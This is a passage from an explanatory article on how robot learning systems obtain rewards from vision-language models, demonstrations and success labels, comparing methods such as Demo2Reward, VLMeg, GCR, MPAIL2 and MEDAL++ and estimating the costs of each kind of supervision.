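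Chen and colleagues did the latter. They had 50 demonstrations for each of six real-robot tasks, some of them clumsy, and used the score to decide how much each step should count when the policy copies them. The weight of a step is

min( exp( 0.2 × (rₜ − rₜ₋₁) ), 2 )

where t counts the sampled points in the video. A step counts double if the probability of "True" rises 32-fold, and less than normally if the probability falls. The weighted policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on all six tasks. With partial credit for finished subtasks, it scored 10 out of 10 instead of 7 on placing a doll in a box, and 3 instead of 2 on placing a toy car in one.

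Each score covers only ten trials, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than any single gain. The experiment also avoids the main danger of a learned reward, which is that a policy can search for its false positives. The policy here only copies recorded demonstrations, so the results don't show how well the reward would hold up under trial and error.

### Why frame order is weak evidence

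Many studies of progress rewards report how well the scores follow the order of the frames in a demonstration. The usual measure is a rank correlation. It replaces each score by its rank among the n scores and compares that with the frame's position:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks for frame i. If the scores rise with every frame, all the differences are zero and ρ = 1.

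A reward equal to the time since the start of the video would get a ρ of 1 on every video, including one of a robot leaning the book against the shelf. Testing only on successful demonstrations can't reveal this problem, because time and progress rise together in them. The value of ρ also doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so a reward that rises from 0.10 to 0.12 over a demonstration gets the same ρ as one that rises from 0 to 1.

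Chen and colleagues acknowledge that frame order doesn't show whether a reward follows the instruction, and their results show that following frame order closely doesn't guarantee good success detection. On successful demonstrations, the smaller Qwen3-VL followed frame order better than the larger one (0.942 against 0.864), but the larger one was better at detecting success. The GVL result in the table is a more direct test, because the rank correlation itself is used as the success score. At 0.728, it separated successes from failures much less well than the other methods did.

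A better test keeps the video fixed and changes the instruction. Chen and colleagues took the final scores of 20 videos under each of 20 instructions and rescaled the grid so that every row and column added up to 1. If a model's scores didn't depend on the instruction, each correct pairing would get 0.05. Correct pairings averaged 0.42 for TOPReward with the smaller Qwen3-VL and 0.149 for Robometer. Robometer's low figure is consistent with its difficulty in telling one drawer from another.

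Even this test uses only finished tasks as wrong answers, so it shows that a reward can distinguish stacking from pouring, but not a shelved book from a leaning one. Testing the latter requires labelled failures at the same task, which the success-detection test includes. A final score that passes such a test is useful for sorting recordings, comparing policies or rewarding whole episodes. Finding out whether the intermediate scores also make good rewards requires training a policy on them.

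### Three demonstrations to write a better prompt

An instruction such as "put the can in the bin" leaves out much of the information a reward model needs, such as whether the can counts as being in the bin while the gripper still holds it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that a general model often labeled the task a success as soon as the robot picked up the object. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, policies trained on the model's judgments collected more and more reward but never succeeded.

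Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to rewrite the instruction before the policy starts training:

1. Label each moment of each demonstration as success or not yet success, and cut the demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames.
2. Have the reward model judge every clip with the current instruction.
3. Show a second vision-language model a demonstration, the instruction and some of the wrong judgments, and have it propose a new instruction.
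4. Keep the new instruction if it scores better on the clips, and repeat from step 3, up to 100 times.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. False positives therefore matter a hundred times more than false negatives. A prompt that rejects everything scores 1.00, just below the perfect 1.01. Once the search finds such a prompt, it rarely moves away from it. Gumbsch's team dealt with this by running the search several times from different starting points.

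On a simulated task of moving a can, three demonstrations were enough to reduce the false positive rate on the clips from 26.1% to 0%. The share of successes accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. Under the scoring rule, that loss counts the same as a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in the false positive rate. The trade is sensible when failures greatly outnumber successes, as they do early in training.

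The new prompts describe how objects look, state the final condition exactly and list details to ignore. Some are odd, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper distorts how the stick looks to the model. This may work with one camera and fail with another, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the prompt could overfit if visual conditions change. They measured the rates above on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the prompt. The failure clips all show successful attempts that are not yet finished, so the search never tests prompts on failures such as a can dropped beside the bin.

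Policy training gives stronger evidence. On four simulated tasks, the rewritten prompts raised success rates by up to 40% over the originals. On one task, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, though the true reward led to peak success rates of only 60% to 80%. RoboReward and a method that compares attempts with a demonstration video mostly failed on these tasks. RoboReward was trained on recordings of real robots, which may explain part of its difficulty with simulated images.

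A real robot arm then learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the rewritten prompt gave a 20% higher success rate than the original one, and about the same rate as a hand-written success test. These results come from one task and are averaged over three training runs. The team recorded 20 demonstrations for the task, and the policy also learned from recorded demonstrations during training.

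### Three videos to show what success looks like

Pictures, as well as words, can be used to show a general model what counts as success. In a test on closing a tap, a general model judged 42% of images correctly when it saw only the current image, and all of them when it also saw the starting scene and a picture of the finished task. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based a reward called VLMeg on this result.

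A picture from another episode may show the tap in a different place, so VLMeg generates a video of success from the current starting image, using a video generator fine-tuned on three to five expert videos of the task. The last frames of the generated video show roughly what success should look like in this episode. A small network, trained on the same expert videos, compares the robot's camera images with those frames.

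If no image in the episode reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the generated picture of success, the reward for success is 0. Otherwise, the system sends the most similar image to GPT-5.5, along with the starting image and the generated picture, and GPT-5.5 answers yes or no. The policy also receives a smaller reward throughout the episode for following the generated video, because random attempts would seldom produce an image similar enough to send to GPT-5.5.

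Choosing the right image matters because the arm can cause the general model to make errors. The model recognised only 20% of successes when the arm was far from the expert's position, but judged every image correctly when it was close. The filter also works as a form of pessimism, since it excludes strange states that the general model might misclassify. However, it may also exclude successes unlike the expert's.

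Both parts of the reward were necessary. When rewarded only for following the video, the policy could copy the expert's arm movements without moving the object. The yes-or-no answers alone gave rewards too rarely for efficient learning.

On 12 simulated tasks, VLMeg trained better policies from scratch than RoboReward, Robometer and three variants of similar models. One of those variants had been fine-tuned on the same three to five videos and still did much worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that general models are better at recognising success than at scoring progress. The comparison is partly confounded, because VLMeg also had a reward for following a video that was not available to the others. Lee and Wagenmaker also found the opposite in simulations with models they trained themselves, where a learned progress score worked much better than a learned yes-or-no reward.

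The real-robot experiments covered closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking cubes, with three expert videos for each task. The robot trained with HIL-SERL, and VLMeg supplied the success reward that a person would otherwise have given by pressing a key. With VLMeg, the success rate rose steadily and the operator had to step in less and less, whereas with RoboReward the success rate didn't improve reliably. In addition to the three videos, the operator gave corrections throughout training, which helped the robot reach states close enough to the generated video to trigger the reward.

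### The examples hidden in pretraining

These methods need few or no examples of the new task, but all of them depend on data that someone collected earlier.

| Reward | Supplied for the new task | Learned from beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned classifier (Xie and colleagues, real robot) | 5 success images | 5,490 labelled images from 122 tasks |
| MPG | 2–25 demonstrations | 600 or 2,000 demonstrations of related tasks |
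| RoboReward | An instruction | 45,072 scored episodes, and the data behind Qwen3-VL |
| TOPReward | An instruction | The data behind the general model |
| Demo2Reward | An instruction and 3 labelled demonstrations in simulation | The data behind the general models |
| VLMeg | An instruction and 3–5 videos, plus corrections on the real robot | The data behind the general model and the video generator |

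A model that scores a task "zero-shot" gets no examples of that task from the user, but it may still have learned from expert data. RoboReward, for example, was trained on recorded demonstrations and on robot attempts that people scored. For a general model, it is hard to establish how many expert recordings the training data contains. These could include public robot datasets and ordinary videos of people shelving books.

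Designing the method also takes some labelled data. Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts, which they needed labels to tell apart. Wrapping the question in a chat format can make the scores much worse, and they recommend checking the prompt for each new model, which also requires labelled attempts.

Pretrained models can still be worth using, since the earlier work is already done, thousands of users can share it, and Lee and Wagenmaker have released their models and data. But they make it harder to tell how much a method learns from the examples themselves. VLMeg needs only three videos from the user when it has GPT-5.5 and a large video generator, which doesn't show that three videos contain enough information to learn what success looks like. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with an open model of 8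 billion parameters, the policies did much worse with the same videos.

Training the policy usually involves further expert data. Lee and Wagenmaker began with a policy trained on a large set of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues began with one trained on 200 hours of recordings and added 50 demonstrations per task. Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to start or support the policy in every experiment. If a team has already recorded demonstrations for the policy, using three of them to improve the reward adds little work beyond marking when each one succeeds.

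## What full demonstrations cost and what they add

Recording a new demonstration takes 7 to 12 seconds at the pace of Johannsmeier and Narang's operator, about as long as arranging and photographing a shelved book. But it also requires an operator who can steer the arm through the task and someone to put the book back afterwards.

A goal classifier uses little of a full demonstration. In the 12-second recording of the book task, only the last three of 120 frames show success. The other 117 contain actions the policy can copy and a route to the goal, so it doesn't have to search blindly. A model can also learn to measure progress from the order of the states. Whether a demonstration is worth more than a picture of its last frame depends on how much the policy needs this extra information.

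### A route to the goal

Suppose a task takes six decisions in a row, each with ten options and only one right choice. A policy that chooses at random completes it once in a million attempts on average. A picture of the end result doesn't change those odds, but one demonstration shows all six right choices.

The policy can learn from the expert's sequence of steps if they are added to its replay buffer, the store of past steps it trains on. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) tested this with an inverse reinforcement learning method that keeps adjusting its reward to score expert states above the policy's. Expert steps made up half of every training batch, so the policy could learn that the expert's route leads to high reward before following it.

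They also tried an addition that uses the expert's next action. The table shows how many training rounds four simulated robots needed to reach 70% of the expert's score, averaged over five runs.

| Robot | No expert steps | Expert steps in the buffer | Expert's next action too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 296 | 160 | 88 |
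| Ant (four legs) | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Each round takes 15,000 steps, 10,000 of which are used only to update the reward. The full method therefore saved about 2.2 million steps on Ant, or 62 hours at ten steps a second. Expert steps alone hardly helped on HalfCheetah, so the policy's problem isn't always the lack of a known route.

The robot's own steps are still necessary. Batches of only expert steps did worse than an even mix. Wu and Choudhury attribute this to the lack of anything to lower the estimated value of states the expert avoided. Results did not differ consistently between batches with 25%, 50% and 75% expert steps.

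### Actions to copy

A replay buffer needs the action taken at each step, so a plain video can't supply it. The last column of the table shows a further use for the actions. To estimate the value of a step, the learner normally looks at the next state s′ and the action its own policy would take there. If the policy is still poor, a state that the expert would turn into a success looks nearly worthless. On expert steps, Wu and Choudhury replace this estimate with

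V(s′) = α log( exp(Q(s′, a_E) / α) + exp(Q(s′, a_π) / α) )

Here a_E is the expert's next action, a_π is the policy's choice, and α controls how smoothly the formula picks the better of the two. With α = 1, the formula gives about 10 when the expert's action is worth 10 and the policy's is worth 4. Using only the policy's action would give 4, apart from a bonus for randomness.

Actions seem less useful for defining the reward. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) compared two learned rewards on a simulated pushing task. One scored the change from one observation to the next, and the other scored the state and the action. Both led to the same success rate, but late in training the action-based reward ranked the robot's attempts no better than chance, while the observation-based reward still had a weak correlation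 of 0.27 with their true quality. By then the policy moved like the expert whether or not the attempt succeeded, so its actions were little help in telling successes from failures.

### An order that measures progress

The order of the frames is available even in a video without actions. Edwards and Isbell (2019), in *Perceptual Values from Observation*, assume that each demonstration ends in success and give every frame a value based on the number of steps left:

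V(sₜ) = γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the number of frames. With γ = 0.99, the last of the 120 book frames has a value of 1, a frame ten steps earlier 0.90, and the first frame 0.30. A network learns to predict these values from images, and the policy can then earn a reward for each step that raises the value:

r = γV(s′) − V(s)

Over an attempt of n steps, the discounted rewards add up to γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. Moving the book towards the shelf and back therefore adds no extra reward. But if this is the only reward, the policy can still increase its total by finishing in a state that the network overrates.

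Edwards and Isbell tested the method in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, using 1,000 episodes from a trained agent. On levels absent from the demonstrations, agents using the method learned much faster than agents trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only at the goal. Edwards and Isbell note that using pictures of the goal requires little demonstration data, but the agent may need more practice.

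The values also depend on the expert's pace. If the expert pauses for three seconds halfway, every frame before the pause loses 26% of its value, although the book is no further from the shelf.

A more serious problem is that a model trained only on successes can give a high score to a robot that moves like the expert but makes no progress on the task. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024) shows a progress model giving a high score to an arm that reached the right final pose without ever picking up the block. The paper's method, GCR, trains the model to rate the last frames of the robot's recent failed attempts as unlike the goal. The model also learns from the order of frames in successful videos, so the correction spreads to earlier states. The policy's reward is the change in the model's score plus a separate reward for success.

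With 20 videos per task and no recorded actions, GCR learned three simulated tasks in all four runs. With 100 videos, it learned to stack blocks in only one of four runs. VICE, GAIL and a progress model without the failure correction generally learned only the easiest task, lifting a cube. The comparison favours GCR somewhat, because it requires information about which attempts failed. On real robots, object detectors or a general vision-language model provided this information, and GCR learned three tasks in one to two hours each. The success reward alone didn't work on any of the three.

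Biza and colleagues then also gave the policy the expert's actions by replaying the demonstrations. The table shows the average score on several simulated tasks, with and without the progress reward. Scores are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Replay and success reward | With progress reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 1 | 28 | 307 |
| Lifting a cube | 5 | 272 | 287 |
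| Moving a can | 20 | 0 | 89 |
| Moving a can | 100 | 0 | 91 |
| Stacking blocks | 20 | 0 | 108 |
| Stacking blocks | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Making coffee | 100 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

For lifting, four more demonstrations helped nearly as much as the progress reward. For the can and the blocks, 80 more demonstrations added nothing, with or without the progress reward. The actions also helped with stacking, which all four runs now learned. The policy still did not learn to make coffee, even with both the demonstrations and the progress reward.

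Replaying the expert's actions narrows what the policy learns. When a four-legged robot with an arm learned to open a drawer, separate GCR runs without replay produced four different ways of opening it, while in the runs with replay the robot always gripped the handle as the expert did. Supplementing five videos of the robot with 100 videos of people opening the drawer also sped up learning. Videos of people require no robot operator, so the order of states can be much easier to collect than the actions.

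### Fifteen demonstrations and a world model

Han and colleagues gave their system, MPAIL2, no actions, success labels or pretrained networks. The task of placing a mug on a plate used 15 demonstrations totalling 1,802 steps, or about three minutes at ten steps a second. An operator recorded them by steering the robot from a keyboard, but the system received only the camera images and the arm's sensor readings.

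While the robot practises, MPAIL2 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of an action. It also learns a reward that is high for changes seen in the demonstrations and low for those in the robot's own attempts. To choose an action, it samples 512 short plans, predicts where each would lead, and blends the 64 that score best. Planning lets the robot respond to a changed reward before its policy has adapted.

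The table compares MPAIL2 with a cloned policy that, unlike MPAIL2, received the expert's actions. Each number comes from about 50 trials across three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 10 | 94% | 100% | 62% |
| Picking up and placing | 10 | 12% | 82% | 68% |
| Mug on plate | 15 | 34% | 55% | 35% |

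On the pick-and-place task, the gain is large at both the best and the final checkpoint, and training took under 40 minutes. On the mug task, the gain disappears at the final checkpoint. The researchers found the best checkpoint by testing the saved ones and judging whether the attempts succeeded. A user who wants 55% success from 15 demonstrations has to do that labelling too, and someone has to put the objects back between episodes.

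The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the learner. With the same demonstrations but no planning, the best results on the last two tasks fell to 16% and 4%.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward tracked progress in the pushing task. The reward was higher when the block ended nearer the goal, but untrained networks produced correlations just as strong, sometimes in the wrong direction. Almost any function of the table's image changes with the block's position, so a correlation with progress is weak evidence that a learned reward captures the task.

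### Progress from the robot's own successes

An expert isn't the only source of successful routes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, build a progress reward from the robot's own attempts. After each attempt, an outcome label puts all its steps in a success set or a failure set. A discriminator f learns to tell the two sets apart, and the reward is

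r = r_out + λ · clip( log( f / (1 − f) ) )

The outcome reward r_out is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight. If holding the book at the mouth of the slot accounts for 10% of the steps in successful attempts and 2% in failed ones, the logarithm is log 5, or about 1.6. A step equally common in both gets 0.

Unlike GAIL, the method never counts the policy's successes as negatives. Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have predictable results, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. Once success is no longer possible, every remaining step earns the minimum, −λβ. A route that still leads to success earns at least that much at each step, plus 1 at the end, so it always earns more.

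The proof assumes that the outcome labels are correct. If they come from a goal classifier that wrongly labels a leaning book as a success, the progress reward will guide the robot towards leaning the book.

On a real arm, the method raised success above 80% on three tasks, with a person labelling the outcomes. The robot made no progress on two of them when it had only the outcome reward. But the starting policy had learned from more than 60,000 recorded trajectories of other tasks and scenes, so the robot began with expert data.

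The method needs some successes to learn from. In simulation, the discriminator began with 20 attempts by the starting policy, whose success rate was as low as 1% on some tasks. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 18%.

Tsao and colleagues also trained new policies with 200 demonstrations on two simulated tasks. The method did about as well as GAIL, which used the same demonstrations but no outcome labels, so labelling the learner's own successes made no visible difference there. The method's advantage appeared when the starting policy could already succeed sometimes.

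### How far practice improved on 50 demonstrations

Sharma and colleagues most directly compare copying demonstrations with practising using a reward learned from them. For each of four real-robot tasks, an operator used a game controller to record 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it. Their system, MEDAL++, trained one policy to do the task and another to undo it. Alternating between the two let the robot practise for hours without a person resetting the scene each time.

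The first policy's reward came from a VICE classifier trained on the ends of the demonstrations. The second policy learned to return to the states the expert had passed through on the way to the goal. Those states make good starting points because they let the robot practice every stage of the task rather than only the beginning.

Sharma and colleagues kept actions out of the reward because the policy network's delay can make the expert's actions wrong for the robot. They still used the actions to guide exploration, by replaying expert steps and penalizing departures from the expert's actions. In simulation, removing both uses of the actions slowed learning more than replacing the group of value networks, the other main improvement, with a single network. The expert's actions helped most when the reward was learned. With the true reward, they sometimes lowered final performance, so the actions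 may partly compensate for errors in the learned reward.

Practice took 10 to 30 hours per task and about 300,000 steps. After the first half hour, a person reset the scene only about once an hour. The table gives success rates over 50 trials.

| Task | Cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, familiar starts | 85% | 100% |
| Lifting a cube, unfamiliar starts | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
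| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The cloned policy often missed the cloth and carried on with the hanging motion anyway. After practice, the robot retried the grasp when it missed. Successful demonstrations rarely show what to do after a missed grasp, which probably explains much of the gain.

The comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, which favours the method whose performance varies more during training. The cloned policy also learned only from the 50 demonstrations of doing the task, while MEDAL++ had 100 recordings and many hours of practice. Nobody tested whether several hundred more demonstrations would have let cloning match MEDAL++.

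### Adding up the cost

A simple formula puts the different kinds of supervision in one unit:

cost = n_D c_D + n_L c_L + h c_H + pF

The first three terms are the numbers of demonstrations, labels and robot hours, each multiplied by its unit cost. The last term is the cost of behaviour trained by false rewards, where p is the probability that the policy learns to exploit the reward without anyone noticing, and F is the cost of finding and fixing this later.

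We can't tell from published counts which kind of supervision is cheaper, because the counts come from different tasks. This comparison therefore uses two invented plans for shelving books. The demonstration plan records 100 demonstrations, uses their last frames to train a classifier and replays the rest to speed up learning. The label plan uses 80 success images and 75 answers, the same numbers as in Singh and colleagues' book task, and needs more practice because the policy has no demonstrations to learn from. The unit costs, robot hours and probabilities are illustrative.

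| | Unit cost | Demonstration plan | Label plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $1 | 100: $100 | 0: $0 |
| Labels, including success images | $0.20 | 0: $0 | 155: $31 |
| Robot hours | $20 | 4: $80 | 10: $200 |
| *Subtotal* | | *$180* | *$231* |
| Undetected exploitation | $1,000 | 10%: $100 | 2%: $20 |
| **Total** | | **$280** | **$251** |

The demonstration plan is $51 cheaper than the label plan without the cost of false rewards, but $29 more expensive with it. The label plan has the lower probability of exploitation because its questions are about the states that the classifier scores highest. With these probabilities, the label plan becomes cheaper overall once an undetected exploit costs more than about $640. If robot time costs more than about $25 an hour, the demonstration plan is cheaper even with false rewards included.

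The least certain number is the probability of exploitation, which none of these studies measured for comparable plans. A team can make it matter less by testing the trained policy. Watching 100 attempts of 12 seconds each would cost about $27 in labels and robot time, and would almost certainly reveal a failure that the policy repeats in most attempts. If one more training run then fixes the problem, the expected totals are about $215 for the demonstration plan and $262 for the label plan. Which plan is cheaper therefore depends on whether the team tests the policy before using it. For the demonstration plan, the test costs much less than the $100 risk it largely removes.

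### When cloning is the better use

Cloning needs no practice on the robot and has no reward for the policy to exploit. It works best when the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet and the task requires little correction along the way. Han and colleagues used cloning with ten demonstrations of pushing a block and reached a 94% success rate, well above that of MPAIL2's final checkpoint.

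In the cube task, whether practice is worth its cost can depend on where the cube starts. If the cube always starts where the expert placed it, practice raises success from 85% to 100%. At $20 an hour, 10 to 30 robot hours of practice cost $200 to $600, enough for 200 to 600 more demonstrations at the price assumed above. If the cube can start anywhere, the cloned policy succeeds only 8% of the time, so practice is much easier to justify, although demonstrations from more varied starts might also help.

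Even when a robot starts somewhere familiar, small disturbances can take it into situations its demonstrations don't cover. In a toy version of this problem, Wu and Choudhury made 20% of the learner's actions random, while the expert's recordings contained no mistakes. The cloned policy couldn't get back to the expert's route, but the policy that practised with expert steps in its buffer learned to do so.

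So it makes sense to try behavioral cloning first and test the policy from realistic starting positions. Fifty attempts at the book task take about ten minutes of robot time, plus resets. If the robot fails because it misses a grasp or drifts off course, practice can teach it to recover. If it already succeeds often enough, training on a learned reward adds work and another possible source of failure.

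Cloning also has an advantage when the route matters as much as the result. A cloned policy will tend to lift the book clear of the vase as the expert did, but a goal classifier gives no reward for avoiding the vase.
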